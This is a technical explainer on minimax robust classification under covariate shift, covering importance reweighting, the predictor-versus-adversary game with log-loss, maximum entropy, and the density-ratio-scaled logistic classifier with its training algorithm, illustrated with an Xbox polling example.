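# Minimax robust classification under covariate shift: a game between predictor and adversary with log-loss

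## Covariate shift and the trouble with reweighting

Minimax robust classification under covariate shift trains a classifier on labelled examples from one population for use on another. The classifier takes an input, such as a patient's test results, and returns a probability for each possible label, such as "ill" or "healthy". Liu and Ziebart proposed the method in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014). They framed it as a game in which a predictor chooses label probabilities and an imagined adversary then chooses the true probabilities, as unfavourably as the labelled data allow. They meant it as an alternative to the standard remedy, reweighting, which works well in theory but often badly on real samples.

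### Two populations, one rule for the labels

Polling is an everyday example. Around the 2012 US presidential election, researchers polled nearly 350,000 people through the Xbox games console. Men made up 93% of the respondents but only 47% of the voting population, according to *High frequency polling*, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample.

Suppose an analyst uses these answers to train a classifier that predicts a person's vote from gender and age. The labelled examples come from the source distribution, P_src, which describes the Xbox respondents. The analyst will apply the classifier to the target distribution, P_trg, which describes all voters. The analyst has inputs for the target (gender and age, from census tables or exit polls) but no labels. The conditional label distribution, P(y|x), is the probability of each label y given an input x, such as the chance that a 25-year-old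 woman votes Democratic.

Covariate shift means that inputs, which statisticians call covariates, occur with different frequencies in source and target while P(y|x) is the same in both. In the poll, this means assuming that a 25-year-old woman with an Xbox votes like 25-year-old women in general. That may be false, and we can't detect the error from unlabelled target data.

If a scandal broke after the poll and 25-year-old women changed their minds, P(y|x) would change, which is a different and harder problem than covariate shift. Label shift is another problem, in which the overall frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms don't change.

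### Log-loss and the uniform baseline

A classifier that returns probabilities needs a score that depends on them, not only on whether its top guess was right. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true label, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is 0.014 bits when that probability is 0.99, 1 bit when it is 0.5, 6.64 bits when it is 0.01, and infinite when it is zero.

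Confident errors therefore quickly dominate the average loss. Suppose a classifier always puts 0.99 on one of two labels and picks the right one 80% of the time. Its average loss is 0.8 × 0.014 + 0.2 × 6.64, or about 1.34 bits. That is worse than the uniform baseline, which gives every label equal probability whatever the input. The baseline's loss is always log2 of the number of labels, which is 1 bit for two labels and 3.32 bits for ten. The confident classifier would need to be right about 85% of the time to match it.

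### The reweighting identity

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over source examples, which under covariate shift is an average over the wrong population. Two ratios measure the mismatch at each input. The density ratio, r(x) = P_src(x)/P_trg(x), is large where an input is typical of the source. The importance weight, w(x) = P_trg(x)/P_src(x), is its inverse. Going by gender alone, a woman in the Xbox poll has r = 0.07/0.53 = 0.13 and w = 7.6, and a man has r = 1.98 and w = 0.51. (Many papers give the name "density ratio" to w as well.)

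Reweighting multiplies each source example's loss by its importance weight. The justification takes one line:

E_src[w(x) · loss(x,y)] = Σ_x P_src(x) · [P_trg(x)/P_src(x)] · Σ_y P(y|x) · loss(x,y) = E_trg[loss(x,y)]

P_src cancels, and because both populations share P(y|x), the result is the expected loss on the target. The estimate is therefore unbiased, requires no target labels, and converges to the right value with enough source examples.

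The cancellation requires P_src(x) > 0 wherever P_trg(x) > 0. Ordinary practice can easily violate this support condition. A lender knows which of its accepted customers defaulted but has no such record for rejected applicants, an example Cortes, Mansour and Mohri use to motivate the subject in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010). If the lender rejected everyone without a job, the source contains no jobless borrowers to reweight. Adil and Błasiok point out in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) that when source and target have no inputs in common, even exact knowledge of both input distributions does not help.

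The classic reference for reweighting is Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which also introduced covariate shift as a problem in its own right. In Shimodaira's analysis, weights are unnecessary if the analyst's family of models contains the true P(y|x). Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) explains that the true conditional distribution has the lowest expected log-loss at every x, so it also has the lowest average loss over any mix of inputs, source or target. Unweighted training therefore finds the true P(y|x) as the data grow, and weights only add noise. Weights help when the model family is wrong. A straight line fitted to a curve has to miss somewhere, and the weights make it miss where the target has few inputs.

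### A few examples with most of the weight

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many hypothetical samples, but an analyst has only one sample, and a handful of its examples may carry most of the weight.

This problem arose in a 2016 tracking poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times, which included a young Trump supporter from Illinois whose weight reached 30 times the average. According to FlowingData's *How one man shifts national polls* (2016), which quotes Nate Cohn of the New York Times, he could move Trump's margin by one point in a panel of around 3,000, and Hillary Clinton took the lead at a time when he was missing from the sample. The Los Angeles Times defended the poll in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016), which put his effect on Trump's support at often less than a point and mentioned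 a heavily weighted young Clinton supporter who pulled the other way. The two accounts are compatible. Thirty average weights among 3,000 people make up 1% of the total, so a margin of about a point depended on whether one man answered that week. If the weights are correct, he introduces no bias, but he makes the estimate unstable.

This instability depends on the second moment of the weights under the source, E_src[w²]. The weights average 1 under the source, so their variance is E_src[w²] − 1. Liu and Ziebart write the second moment as E_trg[w], the average weight under the target, because multiplying by w inside a source average gives a target average. For the Xbox poll weighted by gender alone, it is 4.25. As a rule of thumb, dividing the sample size by this number gives the effective sample size, so 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 235 unweighted ones.

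Cortes and colleagues proved that reweighting can work even when individual weights have no upper limit, provided this second moment is finite. For a loss between 0 and 1 and weights known exactly, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every classifier h in the family at once:

R(h) ≤ R_w(h) + 2^(5/4) · √(E_src[w²]) · [(p · log(2em/p) + log(4/δ)) / m]^(3/8)

Here R(h) is the expected loss on the target, R_w(h) is the reweighted average loss on m source examples, and p measures how flexible the family is. The last term shrinks roughly as m^(−3/8), so halving it takes more than six times the data, compared with four times at the usual square-root rate. For bounded weights they also proved that the error, with some fixed probability, is at least √((E_src[w²] − 1)/4m), so the dependence on the second moment is not just an artefact of the upper bound's proof. Log-loss has no upper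 limit, so the upper bound does not cover it unless the loss is capped first.

Requiring a finite second moment is much less restrictive than requiring bounded weights. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, considers two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie 0.05 standard deviations apart. The curves are nearly identical, yet the weight grows without limit in the tail, while the second moment is only 1.0025. A finite second moment can still be large, however. If the centres are three standard deviations apart, it is about 8,100, and by the rule of thumb above, a sample of 8,100 examples is worth one.

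The relative widths of the source and target distributions matter more than their positions. When both are Gaussian, Cortes and colleagues show that the second moment of the weights is finite only if the source's standard deviation exceeds about 0.71 times the target's. Below that threshold, more data does not solve the problem. For example, if both distributions are centred at zero and the source has standard deviation 1 and the target 10, the weight of the most extreme point in a sample of size m grows like m^0.99. This is almost as fast as m itself, so a few outlying points still determine the classifier even in large samples.

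They also ran a two-dimensional experiment. The labels were positive inside a circle and negative outside, the available classifiers were straight lines touching the circle, and source and target were each an even mixture of two bell curves. When the source's spread was 0.75 times the target's, reweighted training converged fairly fast. When it was 0.3 times, the average error over 40 runs was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points, and the error varied a great deal from run to run. They used the exact weights, so poor estimation of w cannot explain the failure.

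The obvious fix is to make the weights less extreme, which adds some bias. Practitioners often do this by capping them. In the easier version of the same experiment, capping made no difference until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then performance got worse, presumably because those weights were correct and the examples mattered. Averaging the weights within groups of similar size did better and sped up convergence. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) instead raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 applies no correction for the shift and a power of 1 applies the full correction, so the analyst has to choose how much bias to accept in exchange for stability.

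### What is provable in 2025 and 2026

In practice, the analyst must also estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) separates the error caused by wrong weights, which more labelled data will not remove, from the sampling noise described above. The paper's guarantee held less often than promised in one test on real data, and the shortfall was larger on splits where the label frequencies had shifted more. The guarantee relied on the covariate-shift assumption, which was wrong for that data.

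Proofs that cover both parts are recent and still require strong assumptions. In early 2025 Adil and Błasiok described guarantees for covariate-shift algorithms as "sparse", and gave what they called the first formal bounds even for Gaussian inputs. They estimate the average of one unknown bounded function over the target distribution, which is a more modest task than classification. They also show that if the weight exceeds B on a share 2ε of the target, an estimate accurate to ε needs at least on the order of B/ε labelled examples, even when both input distributions are known exactly. With B = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is around 10,000 examples.

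Ren-Rui Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, handle weights that are both unbounded and estimated, for regression (predicting a number under squared error). They need the weights to have a finite moment somewhat above the second. To get close to the best possible rate in all the cases they allow, they need all moments to be finite and many more unlabelled inputs than labelled ones. In the least smooth case, the number of unlabelled inputs must be about the square of the number of labelled ones, so a thousand labelled examples would require about a million unlabelled inputs from each population.

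*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives finite-sample bounds for classification too, using the logistic loss (log-loss for two labels, up to the base of the logarithm). The bounds again assume that the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, which the pair of nearly identical bell curves violates. The rates also get worse as the number of input variables grows. With ten inputs and the lowest whole-number degree of smoothness in the theory, the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/12), ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes about 4,000 times the data. If a two-dimensional summary of the inputs keeps everything relevant to the label, the factor drops to 16. A good summary also leaves out variables that have nothing to do with the label, whose shifts would otherwise inflate the weights.

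The theory has grown since 2014, but it still mostly concerns targets that the source covers reasonably well. Liu and Ziebart were concerned with targets that it covers poorly. In their two-dimensional illustrations, both ordinary and reweighted logistic regression confidently extend a trend from the labelled region into places with hardly any examples. Reweighting changes how much each example counts, but it has no mechanism for making the classifier less confident far from all of them. Each mistake made at 99% confidence incurs a log-loss of 6.64 bits. Their method therefore starts from the question of what a classifier should predict where the labelled data carry little information.

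## The game between predictor and adversary

Many label probabilities fit the data equally well far from the labelled examples. In Liu and Ziebart's game, the predictor chooses the classifier with the lowest worst-case log-loss over these probabilities.

### The rules

The predictor moves first and chooses a probability Q(y|x) for every label y at every input x. It may choose any probabilities at all, whereas ordinary training starts from a family of models such as logistic regression. The adversary then chooses a conditional label distribution of its own, A(y|x), which plays the part of the truth. The payoff is the expected log-loss over target inputs:

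loss(A, Q) = Σ_x P_trg(x) · Σ_y A(y|x) · [−log2 Q(y|x)]

The predictor wants this number to be small and the adversary wants it to be large, so the game is

min over Q of [ max over A in Ξ of loss(A, Q) ]

If A could be anything, the adversary would put all its probability on whichever label Q rates lowest, and the predictor could do no better than the uniform baseline. The adversary's set, Ξ, rules this out. The analyst picks some statistics f(x,y), such as the label itself or the label multiplied by age, and measures their averages c on the labelled source data. Ξ contains every conditional label distribution that reproduces those averages:

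Σ_x P_src(x) · Σ_y A(y|x) · f(x,y) = c

The true P(y|x) belongs to Ξ if c is accurate. Averages from a finite sample are never quite accurate, so in practice Liu and Ziebart allow a small mismatch.

The payoff contains P_trg and the constraint contains P_src, but under the covariate-shift assumption the same A applies to both populations. At an input that is common in the source and rare in the target, changing A shifts the measured averages a lot and adds little to the loss. Where the reverse holds, the adversary can change A almost freely and add a lot to the loss. Liu and Ziebart argue similarly that labels at the fringes of the labelled region could take either value with a negligible effect on the source statistics, so a classifier has no good grounds for confidence about them.

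### A poll with one statistic

The Xbox poll gives a small worked example. Take gender as the only input, so that men make up 93% of the source and 47% of the target. Suppose that 80% of all respondents favour the Democrat (an invented figure), and let this overall share be the only statistic. Ξ then contains every pair of probabilities with

0.93 · A(Democrat | man) + 0.07 · A(Democrat | woman) = 0.80

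The probability for men must be between 78.5% and 86.0%. The probability for women can be anything from 0 to 100%, because so few women took part that their answers barely affect the average. But women make up 53% of the voters, so the Democratic share of the whole electorate could be from 40% to 90%.

If the predictor gives everyone an 80% chance of voting Democratic, the adversary replies with 0% for women and 86.0% for men, and the expected loss is 1.51 bits, compared with 1 bit for the uniform baseline. The predictor's best choice is about 82.1% for men and 52.5% for women, which loses 0.85 bits against every member of Ξ, including that reply.

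The predictor is cautious about women only because the statistic does not determine what share of them favour the Democrat. If the analyst also had an accurate figure for that share, Ξ would contain only one distribution, and the predictor would use it.

### An adversary that stands for ignorance

The adversary need not be a real opponent. It represents what the analyst does not know, since it can vary exactly what the measured averages do not determine. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, called the players in an earlier game of this type "the observer" and "nature". In the version of Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, nature's choice does not depend on the other player's.

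Liu and Ziebart's adversary varies only the label probabilities of the inputs, not the inputs themselves. In machine learning, "adversarial" often suggests an attacker who tampers with inputs, for instance by changing a few pixels so that a classifier misclassifies an image.

### From the game to maximum entropy

Liu and Ziebart use a theorem to turn the game into a single maximization. Solving the game directly would mean minimizing the predictor's worst-case log-loss over every A in Ξ, which looks hard to compute.

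Moving second gives no advantage in this game, though it normally would because the second player has seen the first player's move. Ξ is convex, since any mixture of two distributions that reproduce the source averages also reproduces them. The payoff is linear in A and convex in Q. Grünwald and Dawid explain that for log-loss, and for a convex set that includes its own limit points, one can swap the minimum and the maximum under very general conditions without changing the value.

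So let the adversary move first. The predictor now sees A, and its best reply is to copy it. At any input x, the expected log-loss splits into two parts:

Σ_y A(y|x) · [−log2 Q(y|x)] = H(A) + D(A‖Q)

H(A) is the entropy, the uncertainty in A. D(A‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from A, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The predictor can't change the entropy, but it can remove the divergence by setting Q equal to A. For example, if A gives one of two labels a probability of 70%, predicting 70% gives an average log-loss of 0.88 bits. Predicting 50% raises the loss to 1 bit, and an overconfident prediction of 90% raises it to 1.10 bits.

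After the predictor has copied A, the only loss left is the entropy of A averaged over target inputs. The adversary therefore picks the member of Ξ with the highest target entropy:

max over A in Ξ of Σ_x P_trg(x) · Σ_y A(y|x) · [−log2 A(y|x)]

The same distribution is the predictor's best choice in the original game, where the predictor moves first. The rules allow the predictor to choose a distribution outside Ξ. As Grünwald and Dawid stress, the fact that its best choice lies in Ξ is a result of the analysis, not an assumption.

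If the adversary moved first in the poll and chose 0% for women, the predictor would match that choice, predict every woman's answer correctly with certainty, and lose only 0.27 bits overall. The adversary does better with the member of Ξ that has the highest target entropy, which assigns 82.1% to men and 52.5% to women. Its target entropy is 0.85 bits, the same as the predictor's loss when the predictor moves first.

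For constraints on averages, Grünwald and Dawid give a short proof that avoids the general theorem, and the proof carries over to a shifted target. Let A* be the member of Ξ with the highest target entropy, H*. Under mild conditions, −log2 A*(y|x) is a weighted sum of the statistics multiplied by the density ratio r(x), plus a term that depends only on x. Weighting a target average by r(x) turns it into a source average, and all members of Ξ have the same source averages. A predictor that plays A* therefore loses H* against every member, which explains the constant 0.85 bits in the poll. No other predictor has a better worst case, because every predictor loses at least H* against A*.

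### Where the theorem comes from, and what it assumes

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy in 1957. Under this principle, someone who knows only certain averages should adopt the highest-entropy distribution that fits them. People have applied it widely, but Grünwald and Dawid note that its rationale has often been controversial.

Topsøe supplied a rationale from game theory. In Topsøe's game, the observer picks a code for transmitting observations, nature picks a distribution consistent with what the observer knows, and the observer's loss is the average length of the coded message. A good code uses about −log2 q bits for an outcome of probability q, so this loss is essentially log-loss. Topsøe proved that for a convex set of distributions with bounded entropy, the value of the game is the maximum entropy and the observer has exactly one optimal strategy.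 The theorem also shows that any other strategy has a worst-case loss of at least the maximum entropy plus the divergence between the maximum-entropy distribution and the one the observer used. By the same reasoning, the worst-case loss of the predictor that gave every voter 80% had to be at least 0.99 bits (it was actually 1.51).

Grünwald and Dawid extended the result from log-loss to a large class of other losses and remarked that Topsøe's version seemed to have attracted little attention. Liu and Ziebart then used one input distribution in the payoff and another in the constraints.

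The theorem justifies maximum entropy only to someone who already accepts the worst case as the right standard. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether it is, but they caution that minimax methods have problems of their own and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the usual rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Minimax methods also guard against implausible possibilities. In the poll, Ξ includes an electorate in which 86% of men and no women vote Democratic, and the game treats this like any other possibility unless the analyst adds a constraint that excludes it. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, accordingly describe strict matching of source statistics as the most conservative member of a wider family of methods.

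### Equal source and target

If source and target have the same input distribution, the game gives ordinary logistic regression. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, derive this as one case of a theorem that covers several losses, and trace the underlying connection to Berger and co-authors (1996). Their version uses the input distribution of the training data in both the payoff and the constraints. The adversary must reproduce the training-data average of each input variable multiplied by an indicator for each label. The distribution with the highest entropy under these constraints is the logistic regression model fitted by maximum likelihood, or equivalently by minimizing log-loss on the training data.

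Analysts usually choose the logistic formula in advance, as an assumption about how labels depend on inputs. Here it solves a worst-case problem, with no assumption about the shape of P(y|x). But logistic regression is the cautious choice specifically for a target that resembles the source. Confident predictions at inputs the source rarely contains then add little to the expected loss, because such inputs are rare in the target too. In the poll, if Xbox users had the same mix of men and women as the electorate, the game with one statistic would predict 80% for everyone. With the real mix, the density ratio enters the formula and moves the prediction for women most of the way to 50%.

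### Adversaries that control the inputs

Other researchers have set up similar games that give the adversary quite different powers. Distributionally robust optimization studies decisions that must hold up under a range of possible distributions, called an ambiguity set. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces sets defined by averages to the 1960s, when Isii and, separately, Karlin and Studden used them to show that certain bounds on probabilities could not be tightened. Ξ is closely related to these sets, but it keeps the distribution of inputs fixed and lets only the label probabilities vary.

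Amir Globerson and co-authors let the adversary change the inputs in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (2008), edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Their adversary can set up to K features of each example to zero but can't change the label. Against a linear classifier, deleting the features that contribute most to the right answer does the most harm, so the predictor learns not to rely heavily on any single feature. They had in mind spam filters, where the words that indicate spam change over time, and cameras whose pixels gradually fail. They also wrote that the adversary need not be real, and that actual spammers, who may not know how the filter works, are weaker than the one in the model. The game suits an analyst who doesn't know which measurements will be missing later, but it doesn't model uncertainty about what the labels would be.

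Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, let the adversary choose importance weights. The weights must average 1 over the training examples and cannot exceed a bound, and the analyst can make them depend on groups such as genders or age ranges. In the poll, this adversary could make women count for half of the sample or more, but it could not change their answers. Liu and Ziebart's adversary cannot change women's 53% share of the target, but it can choose how they vote.

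Wen and colleagues used their game to find out when reweighting is worthwhile. If one model in the family has the lowest loss under every weighting the adversary can choose, the analyst can train without weights. Even a wrong model can be good enough. If a straight line stays close to a curve over the whole range, for example, no shift within that range can increase the loss much. As a test, they compared the worst-case loss of the model trained without weights with that of the model trained against the adversary. If the losses differ, no single model is best under all the weightings, so reweighting may help. Equal losses do not guarantee that one model is best under all of them, but Wen and colleagues called the exceptions contrived and found none in their experiments.

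Their motivating case was a medical predictor that clinicians will use on local patients whom its developers have never seen. The developers may have plenty of labelled patients of every type but not know in what proportions these types will appear. The lender with rejected applicants has the opposite problem, because it knows the inputs but lacks the labels. Liu and Ziebart designed their game for the lender's problem, and they admit that it needs a good estimate of the target distribution, which large amounts of unlabelled data often make possible.

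### Adversaries that control the whole distribution

An adversary can also control inputs and labels together, limited only in how far the new distribution may be from the source. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats two such limits as canonical. A divergence ball limits how unequally the adversary may weight the source examples. A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move probability to inputs that the source does not contain, but limits how far. These games require no target data and do not assume that P(y|x) stays the same. They suit an analyst who expects the target to be near the source but does not know in which direction it will differ.

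For classification, the divergence version has a surprising weakness. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that it tends to return the classifier that is best for the source. Their simplest result concerns the error rate, which counts each prediction as right or wrong. The adversary can then do nothing cleverer than put extra weight on all the wrong predictions alike, so the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error. With a limit δ on the chi-squared divergence (the average squared difference between the adversary's weights and 1), a classifier with ordinary error e has a worst-case error of

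e + √(δ · e · (1 − e))

until this reaches 100%. For δ = 0.25, an ordinary error of 10% becomes 25% and an ordinary error of 20% becomes 40%. The ranking of classifiers never changes, so an analyst who minimizes the worst case picks the same classifier as one who ignores the shift.

In practice, people train classifiers with a smoother loss, such as log-loss, and count errors afterwards. Hu and colleagues showed that this does not help much. If the classifier can take any form and the source distribution is known exactly, training against the adversary can give the same top guesses as the best classifier for the source. For finite data and a limited family of models, they considered losses with a single real-valued output, which includes classification with two labels. In that case, every solution that training against the adversary can settle on is also a solution for ordinary training with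 a steeper loss, which penalizes badly misjudged examples more heavily. They concluded that the steeper loss does more harm than good because it makes the classifier sensitive to outliers.

These results concern which label is ranked first and do not show that the probabilities are the same. Hu and colleagues accept that the divergence game may make a classifier more robust when it is evaluated on the training loss itself, so the game could still help an analyst who cares about log-loss on the target.

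Hu and colleagues blamed the mismatch between the training loss and the error rate, and an adversary with too much freedom. To fix this, they built assumptions about the structure of the shift into the game. Liu and Ziebart's game already has considerable structure, because the target inputs are given and P(y|x) is the same in both populations. But their adversary has more freedom in one respect than an adversary confined to a ball. At an input that never occurs in the source, the constraints on Ξ do not restrict A at all, so the predictor's best choice there is to give every label the same probability.

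## The form of the classifier and how it is trained

The label distribution with the highest target entropy has the form of logistic regression with every score multiplied by the density ratio. Liu and Ziebart derive this form with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints. The method also lets them train the classifier without target labels.

### Deriving the formula

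The task is to maximize target entropy over all conditional label distributions A that reproduce the source averages c. The method adds each constraint to the objective with an unknown coefficient. There is one coefficient for each statistic, collected in a list θ, and one coefficient λ(x) for each input, which makes the label probabilities at that input sum to 1. With natural logarithms, the expression to work with is

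Σ_x P_trg(x) · Σ_y A(y|x) · [−ln A(y|x)] + θ · [Σ_x P_src(x) · Σ_y A(y|x) · f(x,y) − c] + Σ_x λ(x) · [Σ_y A(y|x) − 1]

The supplement to Liu and Ziebart's 2017 paper goes through the remaining steps. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each single probability A(y|x) is zero:

−P_trg(x) · ln A(y|x) − P_trg(x) + P_src(x) · θ·f(x,y) + λ(x) = 0

The target density multiplies the entropy because the predictor incurs its loss on the target. The source density multiplies the statistics because the analyst measured them on the source. Dividing by P_trg(x) leaves their ratio in front of the statistics:

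ln A(y|x) = r(x) · θ·f(x,y) + (terms that do not depend on y)

The leftover terms only scale the probabilities so that they sum to 1, which gives the robust bias-aware classifier:

P_θ(y|x) = exp(r(x) · θ·f(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y' exp(r(x) · θ·f(x,y'))

The score of label y is θ·f(x,y), a weighted sum of its statistics. If r(x) = 1 everywhere, the formula is ordinary logistic regression.

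In the poll with one statistic, f is 1 for a Democratic vote and 0 otherwise, and the coefficient that reproduces the 80% average is θ = 0.77. Men have r = 1.98, so their score is 0.77 × 1.98 = 1.52, which gives an 82.1% probability of a Democratic vote. Women have r = 0.13, so their score is only 0.10 and the probability is 52.5%. These are the same predictions that solved the game.

### How the density ratio changes a prediction

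With two labels, only the difference s between their scores matters, and the probability of the higher-scoring label is 1/(1 + exp(−r(x)·s)). For a score difference of 1, the formula gives:

| Density ratio r(x) | Probability of the higher-scoring label | Log-loss if that label is right (bits) | Log-loss if it is wrong (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.03 | 5.80 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.45 | 1.89 |
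| 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score, which represents the evidence about the label, is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how typical the input is of the source compared with the target.

Where the source has no probability mass, r(x) = 0 and every label gets the same probability. A lender who rejected all jobless applicants would therefore get a prediction of 50% for each of them. Liu and Ziebart point out that the robust formula, unlike reweighting, doesn't need source examples wherever the target has inputs, because it still gives a defined prediction where there are none.

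At the opposite extreme, where the target density shrinks towards zero but the source density does not, the ratio grows without limit and the prediction approaches certainty, unless the top scores are tied. Even a cautious method becomes this confident because the adversary in the game must reproduce the source averages, and it loses least by placing the necessary certainty where the target has few inputs.

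Such predictions can still incur a large loss. With r = 20 and a score difference of 0.5, the classifier gives the favoured label a probability of 0.99995, and the log-loss is 14.4 bits if that label is wrong. This is tolerable on average over the target, because the loss from an error grows roughly in proportion to r, while an input with r = 20 is 20 times rarer in the target than in the source. But an analyst with a small target sample may still draw one of these inputs. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) lists overconfidence at large ratios among the weaknesses of the robust approach.

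### Confidence and the predicted label

For a fixed θ, the density ratio never changes which label is the most probable. It multiplies all the scores at an input by the same positive number, so their order stays the same. Segovia-Martín and colleagues draw a practical conclusion: an analyst who only needs the top label can classify a new input without knowing its ratio. (At r = 0 all labels tie, and the scores still provide an order if one is needed.)

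However, the ratio also affects how θ is fitted, which can change the predicted label. Suppose a source has equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old people, of whom 10%, 40% and 95% have some condition. The analyst codes age as −1, 0 and 1, and uses two statistics, the label and the label multiplied by age. The averages of these statistics do not determine the three percentages. If the target has the same age mix as the source, the highest-entropy solution gives the middle-aged a 47% probability of having the condition. If half of the target is old and a quarter is in each of the other groups, the solution gives them 55%. The predicted label for the middle-aged therefore changes from negative to positive, even though the labelled data are the same.

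In this example the first answer is correct, since the true figure is 40%. Under the second target, the adversary gains more from uncertainty about old people, so it lowers their probability and raises that of the middle-aged to compensate. A third statistic that measured the middle-aged separately would prevent this.

### A gradient without target labels

Training means finding θ. Substituting the formula back into the expression with the multipliers shows that the best θ maximizes the expected log-probability of the target labels:

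L(θ) = Σ_x P_trg(x) · Σ_y P(y|x) · [r(x) · θ·f(x,y) − ln Z(x)]

This is the same as minimizing expected log-loss on the target, which seems to require target labels. The gradient, the direction in which θ should move to increase L most steeply, does not. Differentiating brings out a factor r(x):

∇L = Σ_x P_trg(x) · r(x) · [Σ_y P(y|x) · f(x,y) − Σ_y P_θ(y|x) · f(x,y)]

Since P_trg(x) · r(x) = P_src(x), the target density cancels:

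∇L = c − Σ_x P_src(x) · Σ_y P_θ(y|x) · f(x,y)

The first term of the gradient is the average of the statistics under the true source labels. The second is their average on the same source inputs under the classifier's label probabilities. Labelled source examples are enough to estimate both terms, and the gradient is zero when they are equal.

In reweighted logistic regression, the gradient multiplies each source example's contribution by its importance weight, so a woman's answer in the Xbox poll would count 7.6 times. The robust gradient weights all examples equally. The density ratio appears only inside P_θ, which stays between 0 and 1, so one unusual example can't dominate the sum.

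*Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) says that reweighting approximates the training objective from a sample, whereas the robust method approximates only the gradient. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because applying the usual reweighting to the log-loss of the robust formula gives exactly the robust gradient. Each example's loss is multiplied by w(x), its gradient contains a further factor r(x), and the two factors multiply to 1. The stability therefore comes from the form of the classifier, since r(x) is small where w(x) is large, and the prediction there hardly responds to θ.

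This also lets an analyst fit the model with any logistic regression software that accepts custom statistics and example weights, by multiplying each example's statistics by r(x) and giving the example the weight w(x). Without the weights, the model would have the correct form but would be fit to the wrong population.

The objective itself can also be estimated. It equals θ·c minus the target average of ln Z(x). The first term needs labelled source examples, but the second needs only unlabelled target inputs because Z(x) does not depend on the true label. Segovia-Martín and colleagues train their classifiers this way. The gradient then contains r(x) explicitly, averaged over target inputs, so a few inputs with very large ratios can make it noisy. Their own variant avoids this problem by keeping the multiplier in the formula at or below 1.

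### The training algorithm

The algorithm in Liu and Ziebart's 2014 paper is plain gradient ascent. It takes the labelled source examples, the two input densities, the statistics and their measured averages c̃, and a schedule of step sizes. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Set every coefficient in θ to zero, which makes all predictions uniform.
2. For each source example and each possible label, compute the score and multiply it by the density ratio at that input.
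3. Exponentiate the results and divide by their sum to get label probabilities.
4. Average the statistics over the source inputs using these probabilities, and subtract the result from c̃.
5. Move θ a small step in the direction of this difference, with a correction for regularization.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the corrected difference is smaller than a chosen threshold.

In the poll, the first pass predicts 50% for everyone. The measured Democratic share is 80%, so the difference is 0.30, and a step size of 1 takes the coefficient θ to 0.30. The classifier now predicts 64% for men and 51% for women, which averages to 63% on the source. The remaining difference of 0.17 takes θ to 0.47, and the next pass takes it to 0.56. The steps get smaller until θ settles at 0.77. The prediction for women moves by only 2.5 percentage points in total, because their score has so little weight.

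L is a concave function of θ, so it has no inferior local peaks in which the algorithm could get stuck. With suitable step sizes it reaches the global optimum. (Anyone who implements the published listing should check a sign: it adds the regularization term to the gradient, but the stated objective requires subtracting it.)

Training uses the ratio only at source inputs, while prediction uses it at each new target input. A new target population changes the ratio everywhere, so the analyst has to refit θ even though the labelled data and the measured averages are the same.

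### Regularization as slack

To allow for sampling error, Liu and Ziebart let the adversary's averages differ from the measured ones by up to a distance ε. In the training problem, this slack turns into a penalty on large coefficients:

maximize L(θ) − ε · ‖θ‖

Here ‖θ‖ measures the size of the coefficients. Using the sum of their absolute values corresponds to a separate limit of ε on the mismatch in each average, while using their Euclidean length corresponds to a limit on the Euclidean length of all the mismatches together. Penalties like these are common in machine learning, usually to discourage complicated models, but in the robust game the penalty reflects how far the adversary may depart from the measurements.

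Suppose the analyst in the poll allows a slack of two percentage points, about the usual 95% margin of error for a random sample of 1,500 people. The adversary uses all of it and lowers the Democratic share from 80% to 78%, which increases the target entropy. The predictions fall from 82.1% to 79.9% for men and from 52.5% to 52.3% for women.

Standard bounds on sampling error indicate how much slack is reasonable. For ten statistics with values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, which Liu and Ziebart use in their 2017 analysis, puts all ten averages measured from 1,000 independent examples within 0.055 of their true values with 95% probability. With 100 examples, the margin is 0.17. Liu and Ziebart consider this an advantage over reweighting, for which the right penalty depends on how well the source sample represents the target. In their 2014 experiments, logistic regression and reweighting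 needed heavy penalties to avoid extreme losses, while the robust classifier needed only a mild penalty that reflected sampling error.

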